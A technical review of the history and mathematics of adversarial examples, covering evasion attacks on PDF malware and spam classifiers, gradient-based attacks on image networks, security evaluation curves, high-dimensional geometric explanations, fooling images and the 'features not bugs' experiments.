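The algorithm takes a small step against the slope of *g*, moves back to the nearest permitted point if it exceeds the limit, and repeats until the score stops falling. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and made the answer as wrong as possible within that limit, because a defender could block an input that only just crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong answer and searched for the smallest change that would produce it.

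Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Each classifier represented a file as a list of counts, one for each of about 100 keywords that describe the file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, so the attack could only add them. They set each classifier to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear support vector machine then missed almost every malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. The nonlinear version failed in the same way, but only after more keywords were added. The experiment changed the keyword counts without building the corresponding files, which they argued would be straightforward.

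Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the search stopped after a few steps. The score of such a network is almost flat far from the threshold, so the search had almost no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards a file for resembling known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction, and the attack evaded the networks far more often.

They also attacked classifiers whose weights they treated as unknown. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target classifier, attacked the substitute, and tested the results on the target. Without the added term, this succeeded only slightly less often than attacking the target directly. *Wild Patterns* describes this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples can transfer between models.

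*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* also demonstrates an attack on MNIST, in which an altered 3 is classified as a 7. Biggio and Roli later described the paper's digit results as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the classifier in the 2013 demonstration was linear and trained on 100 digits. The changes were large, with a limit of 5,000 brightness steps in total over the whole image, or 19.6 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 that were only 19.9 apart by the same measure.

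The PDF experiment is the stronger evidence. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits it as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors could fail in this way. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same kind of attack to show that their earlier confidence was misplaced.

### Who was first

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the study of attacks on machine learning began in 2014. They date the field to the spam papers of 2004 and mention earlier work in which fake fingerprints deceived identity checks. They also list a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as a sign that the field was well established before anyone attacked deep networks. They date papers by peer-reviewed publication, which is partly why they give 2014 for the work of Szegedy and colleagues, released in December 2013.

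Goodfellow describes the gradient attacks of Biggio and Szegedy as concurrent work and acknowledges that Biggio published first. His evidence that Szegedy's work was already under way is the 2012 e-mail, and Szegedy's recollection of an unpublished finding would date it earlier still. Biggio and Roli write of a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. Both sides took part in the events and have credit at stake, so their agreement on the order of publication and the independence of the two discoveries is some evidence for both points. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review by people from neither group, also states that the field precedes deep learning.

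The remaining dispute is mostly about definition. If an adversarial example must look unchanged to a person, as in the 2013 vision paper, a spam message with 20 extra words does not qualify. Goodfellow now prefers to count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. By that definition, Graham-Cumming and Dalvi had adversarial examples in 2004.

The most obvious new feature of the vision result was that the changes were imperceptible. A reader can see the words added to a spam message, which is acceptable to the spammer as long as the sales pitch remains intact. The altered bus looked exactly like the original, so the error could not be blamed on a strange input. The vision attack also fooled AlexNet, which had won the leading contest in its field, whereas Biggio's networks had one hidden layer and took about 100 keyword counts as input.

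Biggio and colleagues had already shown transfer between models of the same type trained on different files. Szegedy and colleagues extended it to networks of different designs and to networks whose training sets shared no images.

The vision experiments also involved no attacker, which probably did the most to change how people understood test scores. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the usual ways of measuring performance were unsuitable for judging security, because an intelligent adversary changes the data in security applications, unlike in the classical setting. A reader could accept this and still trust a test score for a program that labels holiday photographs, which nobody has much reason to attack. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in such a program, so people could no longer treat it as a problem specific to security work.

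### Why ordinary testing missed the failures

Some of the reasons come from people who took part, while others are inferences from how the tests worked. The most basic one is inferred from what a test set is. If one natural photograph in a million happened to contain a damaging pattern, a test set of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. If it did include one, the error would count the same as any other, because a test score does not measure how close a misclassified image is to one the model gets right.

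The spam research shows that even a test set full of evasion attempts may not show how a filter handles attacks designed against it. Lowd and Meek tested their filters on real mail from May 2004, when so many spammers were padding messages with random words that random words had become a sign of spam. Those spammers were trying to beat the filters of the day, not the two that Lowd and Meek had just trained. Testing a classifier against attacks designed for it requires someone to build the inputs after the classifier exists.

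Engineers tested classifiers on noisy inputs or trained them on shifted and recoloured copies, but random alterations like these almost never produce the change that causes an error. It is again an inference that this misled people about image classifiers, although the noise results of Szegedy and colleagues make it plausible. Graham-Cumming documented the same contrast directly in spam filtering. Adding random words got spam through a filter only 0.04% of the time, which made the filter look very robust, but adding words learned from feedback got spam through the same filter.

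Goodfellow recalled that ordinary mistakes overshadowed contrived ones until about 2013. That fits large photographs, on which even AlexNet often erred. It fits handwritten digits less well, because the best error rates on MNIST were already far below 1% in 2012 and Szegedy's search for contrived mistakes also worked on small digit networks. Researchers could have looked for such mistakes there before AlexNet. Goodfellow is probably right about what most people found interesting, but his account can't be the whole explanation.

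The necessary tool also existed. In 2002, Golland published a technique for calculating how to change an input to move it towards the other class, and Biggio and colleagues credit their method to it. Golland wanted to understand and visualise the differences a classifier had found between two groups. Szegedy had also set out to understand a classifier. Other researchers who calculated such gradients may have missed the failures because they were looking for pictures that would explain the classifier, but this is an inference.

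Biggio and Roli also document that vision researchers kept rediscovering what security researchers had already published. Their examples include attacking a smoother substitute when the target's gradient is useless, and taking repeated gradient steps with a return to the permitted region. Both techniques build on methods in the 2013 PDF paper. It is unclear whether the separation between the two fields delayed the discovery. Before 2013, security researchers had published attacks on linear classifiers and increasingly hoped that nonlinear ones were safer, so a vision researcher who had read all their work might have felt reassured about neural networks.

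The historical record shows what people published, in what order, and which methods were available to them. It is much weaker evidence of causes, because nobody can rerun the decade with one factor changed. The closest comparison is with spam researchers, who found such failures some nine years before vision researchers published theirs. Spam researchers had real opponents, which suggests that motive mattered. But they also used linear filters, whose weak points anyone could read off the weights, so they may equally have been first because the failures were easier to find. The published record also omits what people saw but did not write up. Others may have seen the same behaviour before Szegedy and taken it for a programming error.

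### Plotting accuracy against attack strength

Security researchers had also worked out a form of test that could have revealed the problem. Biggio and Roli call its result a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis gives the strength of the attack, such as the largest change it may make to an input, and the vertical axis gives the accuracy that remains. In terms of the robust risk *R*<sub>ε</sub>, the ideal curve is

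$$A(\varepsilon) = 1 - R_\varepsilon(f)$$

At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, so the curve starts at the ordinary test accuracy, the only point a standard evaluation reports. Biggio and Roli use a hypothetical pair of classifiers to illustrate that the one with higher test accuracy can collapse at a smaller ε and end up less accurate than the other. Lowd and Meek's two filters had behaved much like this against an attacker who could send test messages.

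Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for their PDF detectors, plotting the share of missed malware against the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50. Biggio and Roli later drew one for the vision system of a humanoid robot, the iCub, which had learned to recognise 28 household objects. The system's accuracy fell as the permitted change grew, and it classified one altered picture of a laundry detergent as a cup. A version that rejected unfamiliar-looking inputs did better against small changes but made some extra errors on unaltered images. Rejection stopped helping against larger changes, because inside the network the altered images had become indistinguishable from genuine examples of the wrong class.

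The curve also shows why Biggio and Roli object to judging security by the smallest change that fools a classifier. That change measures how sensitive the classifier is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will use the whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. A curve drawn from such attacks shows a defender the expected loss of accuracy at each budget.

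The curve depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Random noise, for instance, would have given the layered digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues an almost flat curve well past the size at which a deliberate search reduced their accuracy to zero. A measured curve is therefore only an upper limit on the true one, as the PDF experiments had already shown. Biggio and colleagues plotted curves for the same neural networks with and without the attack's term for resembling harmless files, and the networks looked robust only without it.

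## Mathematical explanations of failures close to correct inputs

The gap between the effects of random noise and those of a deliberate search also appears in linear classifiers when the image has many pixels, so it is not peculiar to neural networks. Most other explanations of adversarial examples also concern spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they differ on whether the cause is the data, the networks or the training.

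### Small changes that add up

Let *w* be a linear classifier's list of weights, so that an image *x* gets the score *w·x*, the weighted sum of its pixels. Adding a change *η* to the image shifts the score by *w·η*. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way. With *n* pixels and an average weight size of *m*, Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the total is

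$$w\cdot\eta = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. Most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or ε*m*√*n* if all the weights are equally large. In that case, the aligned change is √*n* times as strong as the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. The ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit (784 pixels) and 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph (150,528 values). It is lower if the weights differ in size.

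For example, suppose a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, separates 3s from 7s with weights of average size 0.02. It gives one image of a 3 a score of 2.94, or a 95% probability of being a 3. With ε at 0.25, the aligned change lowers the score by 3.92, and the probability falls to 27%. A random change of the same size typically moves the score by 0.14, which leaves the probability between 94% and 96%.

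A neural network has no single list of weights, but near any given image the slopes of its loss with respect to the pixels play the same part. The fast gradient sign method computes those slopes once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x,y)\big)$$

For logistic regression this is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. For a network it is only an approximation, which works well if the network behaves almost linearly over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would, because designers deliberately choose nearly linear components to make networks easy to train. Their main results were these:

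| Classifier | Data | ε | Error after the attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

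The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The last classifier in the table is far from linear, since its score for a digit decreases with distance from a stored template. It was still often wrong, but its confidence in those mistakes was close to zero, as the linear explanation would predict.

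A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is clearly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that an MNIST pixel effectively records either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed the label a much larger network gave to a photograph.

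The linear explanation also accounts for some of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, the same change to an input should shift their outputs in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested two other models on them. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, the softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. They also trained maxout networks on digits with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, but the error rate on adversarial examples was still 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

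The linear argument explains why an aligned change does more damage than a random one, but not why the boundary is close enough to reach. The shift ε*mn* grows with the number of pixels, but the score it has to overcome may grow too. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the ε an attacker needs depends on how far the image is from the classifier's boundary. Replacing each pixel with four copies and keeping the same weights quadruples both the score and the possible shift, so the attacker needs the same ε. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks with many small steps beat the one-step method, which suggests that the curvature of real networks also matters.

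### How errors under noise locate the nearest error

Random noise can show how far away the boundary is. Suppose every pixel of an image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, no matter how many pixels there are. If noise causes errors in a share μ of the noisy copies, the boundary must lie at the distance

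$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the case of a classifier with an error of 1% under noise of σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noisy images are much further away, because the noise also moves the image in all the directions that don't matter. The noise has a typical length of σ√*n*, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 39 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In a test on the photograph, such a classifier would be right for 99 out of 100 noise samples of length 39, yet a change of length 0.23 could cause an error. Altering about 3,500 of the photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each produces a change of that length.

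Even a large reduction in the error rate under noise moves the boundary only a little farther away. At σ = 0.1, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to less than two in a million for the distance to double from 0.23 to 0.47. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15. Under that noise, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new ones.

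The formula shows that the noise tests Szegedy and colleagues ran on digits already contained evidence of nearby errors. One of their networks had 5% error under noise of size 0.3. In a linear classifier, that rate would put the nearest error about 0.5 away, while the search found errors about 1.6 away on average. The agreement is rough, partly because the 5% is an average over digits that differ in fragility.

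Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error by taking repeated small gradient steps. For most images, the error they found was about as far away as the formula predicted from the noise level. Individual images could differ considerably from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, the share of noisy copies labelled as a miniature poodle predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

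### Why errors on a sphere are close to everything

The next argument does not assume a linear boundary. In a high-dimensional space, any set of errors that is not vanishingly small must lie close to most points, whatever its shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

On the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1, a cap that covers 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98, near the pole. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, such a cap begins at a height of about 0.10, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. If a model's errors fill that cap, a random point is usually a short step from an error. A theorem called an isoperimetric inequality shows that a cap is, on average, further from other points than any other region with the same share of the surface, so arranging the errors differently would bring them closer.

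Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification task around this fact. One class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere nevertheless found errors, on average 0.18 from a random starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart. For any classifier with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, their theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error to roughly

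$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A simpler network in the same study had almost perfect accuracy even though most of its learned coefficients were wrong. After a suitable rotation, it multiplies each of a point's 500 squared coordinates by a learned coefficient, adds the results, and classifies the point as "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of them were outside that range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, and the coefficients implied an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or lower. Errors are this rare because a random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. This doesn't happen for a point that lies along a single axis, so the network misclassifies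 it if that axis's coefficient is out of range.

With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network found a perfect solution with no adversarial examples, so adversarial examples are not inevitable on the spheres. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss on test points fell further while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

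### What accuracy reveals about nearby failures

For the spheres, accuracy provides information about worst-case behaviour, because the error rate alone limits how far errors can be from correct inputs.

On MNIST, a test accuracy near 99% does not determine how far digits are from the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues considered a hypothetical classifier that errs only on the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. Its test error would be 1%, and the nearest error would be 6.59 away on average. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower test error, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only about 1.3 away. No trained model had the hypothetical error region, but the example shows that a theorem as strong as the one for spheres cannot hold for MNIST.

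Accuracy under heavy noise is much more informative, although it is also an average over random samples. Another isoperimetric inequality applies here, and it holds for any model. If a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The inequality covers only the noisy copies, so Ford and colleagues rely on their measurements for the original image. They also found an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but was no better under noise. Noise tests would take little computation to add to a test score, but they are a poor substitute for a search because they can miss a narrow region of errors.

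### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result about any classifier, even one with no errors on unaltered images. Images with *n* pixel values between 0 and 1 fill an *n*-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let *U* be the class's highest probability density, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a misprint in the theorem. In the corrected form, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

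$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

If *U* is 1, a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images. That is a very short distance in the cube for CIFAR-10, which measures about 55 from corner to opposite corner.

But a class with *U* equal to 1 consists of random static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, which confines each class to a tiny part of the cube and makes *U* very large. To estimate the size of that part, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated tens of thousands of altered copies of the images, so as to have enough of them, and drew the tightest box they could around each class. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At such high densities, the probability in the theorem falls below zero for any small change. Even for the least confined class in the study, the theorem would guarantee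 something only once changes reached about 0.46 per value, nearly half the range from black to white. The boxes are crude, but their volumes would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to guarantee anything about small changes.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that the theorem explains imperceptible changes is that it applies to every way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If it guaranteed that an imperceptible change could alter the answer for most photographs, people would put photographs that look the same to them into different classes. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves the related result that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a very small volume. Photographs appear to meet that condition, but the classes must also lie far enough apart.

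Other researchers have estimated the limit directly by representing a classifier's errors as a region that contains a given share of the images and searching for the region with the fewest other images within the budget. With the method of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), the best estimate of the robust accuracy possible on CIFAR-10 was about 82% when no value changes by more than 8/255. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a better region and raised the estimate to above 93%. One of the more robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied reaches 71%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of the failures on these datasets, but they showed only that a suitable error region exists, not that training could produce a classifier with it. *Understanding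 Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such estimates misstate the limit because they ignore the images' labels.

Since photographs fill so little of the cube, the errors may come from the space around them. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that a network can learn a boundary that separates the training images correctly but still misclassify points just off the thin surface that contains them. That surface has few dimensions and thousands lead away from it, so an attacker has many directions to choose from. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Gilmer and colleagues found errors without leaving the sphere that held the data.

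### Larger images and untrained networks

To study whether more pixels make classifiers easier to fool, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to image size. An ordinarily trained classifier was still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, so the variety of the images mattered more than their number of dimensions.

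Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated pictures, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They then measured the mean squared change in pixel values needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

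The largest images had 39 times as many values as the smallest. If the total length of the attacker's change had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. If robustness had kept pace with the size of the image, as in the theorem about enlarged digits, the mean squared change would not have fallen at all. The results lie between these two cases. As resolution increased, the attacker's total change became somewhat longer, but it was spread over so many more pixels that it was harder to see. The classes also occupied a smaller and smaller part of the cube, which removes an obstacle to robust classification in principle. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing fragility comes from the data and the geometry together or from the design of the networks.

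A recent theorem suggests that these failures can stem from a network's design. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) considers convolutional networks with random weights that choose between two classes by the sign of their output. For a given image with bounded pixel values, a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step is constant, regardless of the image's size. In most images, this length is comparable to one typical pixel value, spread over the whole image.

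Their proof is close to the linear explanation. The network's output is at most some constant *a*, its slope is at least some constant *C*, and within a distance of 2*a*/*C* the slope changes by no more than *C*/3. Following the slope that far therefore lowers the output by at least 2*a*/*C* × 2*C*/3, or 4*a*/3, which takes it below zero. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), had shown only that such examples exist, and at a greater distance. The new proof applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth components, which excludes the ones in AlexNet that replace negative numbers with zero. The main limitation is that "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and have no meaningful accuracy. The theorem therefore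 shows that these networks are fragile before training, but not that they must remain fragile afterward.

### The range of inputs that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, whether correctly or not. They sampled the manifold for "cat" by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network gave "cat" a probability of 90%. The network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero.

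They measured the spread of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which samples vary substantially, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the network's samples and about 10 for real photographs of a class. The second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for photographs. The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either. If the inputs that the network classifies as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to one of them.

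Part of this result probably comes from the sampling. If images of static need to change only slightly to reach 90% confidence, they will still look like static and vary in almost every direction, whatever the shape of the region. The high dimension would then largely reflect how little the images changed. An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, is consistent with this. The samples for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as those for "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like static. The comparison with human perception is also narrow, since it uses photographs and leaves out the many grainy or distorted pictures that people would still call a cat.

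Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions that lay further from random static. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of photographs. A few of their samples resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. The link between robustness and lower dimension is a correlation, and adversarial training may cause both. Salvatore and colleagues see their account as competing with the idea that networks rely on real patterns too faint for people to see, because that idea would not explain why the whole region shrinks.

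### Existence and ease of search

Most of these theorems show that a failure exists within some distance, but not how hard it is to find. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could be safe in practice because finding a failure takes too much computation. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard for common networks, which means that the time every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

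Adversarial examples became a practical problem because an attacker needs only some nearby error, and the gradient usually points towards one. Experiments with the fast gradient sign method show this, and Daniely and Mehalel prove it for their random networks. But the gradient is not guaranteed to help. On spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search by Gilmer and colleagues stopped finding errors once the networks had trained for long enough, though they point out that this does not prove there were none.

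## Experiments on what accurate classifiers had learned

Geometry helps to explain where a classifier's errors lie, but not what the classifier had learned that made it accurate on ordinary test images. From 2014 on, researchers tried to find out whether accurate networks had learned what a bus or an ostrich looks like, or something else that happens to give the same answers on photographs.

### Readings of the failures in 2014

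The "Potemkin village" comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues was the harshest early verdict. They were also disappointed for a practical reason. Vision researchers had started to use the numbers inside convolutional networks to measure how alike two pictures look, and that measure is flawed if two pictures that nobody can tell apart produce the numbers of different objects. They still thought the flaw could be fixed. A network with enough units can represent almost any function, including one that is stable around every training image, but ordinary training does not optimize for stability.

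Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, was milder. He presented slides on the subject to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and published them in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Under the heading "be careful what you wish for", he suggested that the network was doing exactly what its designers had built it to do. Training rewards correct answers on the images in a collection, and what the network does at a small scale in the wide gaps around those images doesn't affect its score. Shalizi wrote incorrectly that ten million images are far fewer than the dimensions of the input space, which number only about 150,000 for a colour photograph of the usual size. The gaps still exist, because the number of images needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimensions.

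Martin Azizyan, who was in the audience, said that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of images without affecting its average risk. Shalizi agreed, but suggested that it would be hard to prove that such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists. He and Goodfellow disagreed about whether to fault the network or the task people had set it, though neither disputed the test scores. Neither had an experiment that showed what networks were using to get those scores.

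### Confident labels for meaningless images

Szegedy and colleagues had kept a picture recognisable while changing the label a network gave it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for pictures that a network would label with great confidence, without requiring the pictures to look like anything. They had hoped the results would be recognisable.

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm. For each category, it keeps the picture to which the network has given the highest probability so far. It picks one of these pictures at random, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the result gets a higher probability for any category than the picture kept there, the new picture replaces the old one. In one version, every pixel could change independently, which produced pictures like television static. In the other, a small network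 of formulas computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. The second method could also produce recognisable pictures, since users of a website called PicBreeder had already bred some with it.

In fewer than 50 generations, an evolutionary algorithm produced static that a digit network with a test error of 0.94% classified as a particular digit with 99.99% confidence. A version of AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in real photographs.

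AlexNet divides a total probability of 1 among 1,000 labels, so 99% for "starfish" means that the picture fits "starfish" far better than the other 999 labels, not that it resembles a starfish. Nguyen and colleagues similarly explain that a classifier only learns to draw boundaries between categories, so each category can include far more than real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues later measured this effect. An ordinary test cannot reveal it because every test photograph belongs to one of the categories. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an early article for general technical readers, Goodfellow reported that one network confidently classified about 70% of random noise samples as horses.

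The patterns did share some features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" pattern had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" pattern had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that networks learn local parts of objects but not how the parts fit together.

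Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results when they retrained the networks on fooling images, labelled as an extra class. They retrained the digit network 15 times, evolving new images each time, until the extra class, added to the ten digits, made up a quarter of the training data. Evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, one round of retraining cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the extra class, so it had largely learned to recognise the style of the pattern generator.

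*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested networks and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to go by shape. Texture is visible to people, and in ordinary photographs it is good evidence of what an object is, because an elephant's skin and outline nearly always appear together. Accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore reveals little about whether a network goes by shape or texture.

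### New test images for old benchmarks

The gap between high scores and odd failures also had a more mundane possible explanation. Researchers had compared thousands of designs on the same few test sets, which might have inflated the scores. If so, the scores would have been unsound evidence of reliability even without adversarial examples, and those examples would have added little to the case against them.

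In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested whether models had been overfitted to the benchmarks' test images. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the models had been overfitted to the old test images, the latest and most heavily tuned ones should have lost most of their lead on the new images.

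Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to new images that were slightly harder than the old ones. Test scores were therefore good for comparing models, but less good for predicting how often a model would be right on photographs that someone else had collected, even with the same instructions. This weakness is in the i.i.d. assumption and doesn't involve attackers. The networks had evidently learned something that carried over to new photographs, so their accuracy still needed an explanation.

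### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that this something includes patterns that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging change within the budget:

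$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+r)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pattern measures +1 in every picture of a cat and −1 in every picture of a dog, so it predicts the label perfectly. If a permitted change can move the measurement by 3, an attacker can lower a cat picture's measurement to −2, so the pattern is useful but not robust. Training to minimise average error does not penalise a classifier for using it.

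To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each training picture a new label, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every bird becomes a "cat".
3. Alter the picture with repeated gradient steps until the network gives it the new label, keeping the change within an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 brightness steps per value.
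4. Store the altered picture with its new label and discard the old one.
5. Train a fresh network on these pairs alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the second version of this training set is wrong from beginning to end. A network that learned from the visible animals would call every bird in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The actual scores were far higher:

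| Training set | Accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on the normal test set for nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
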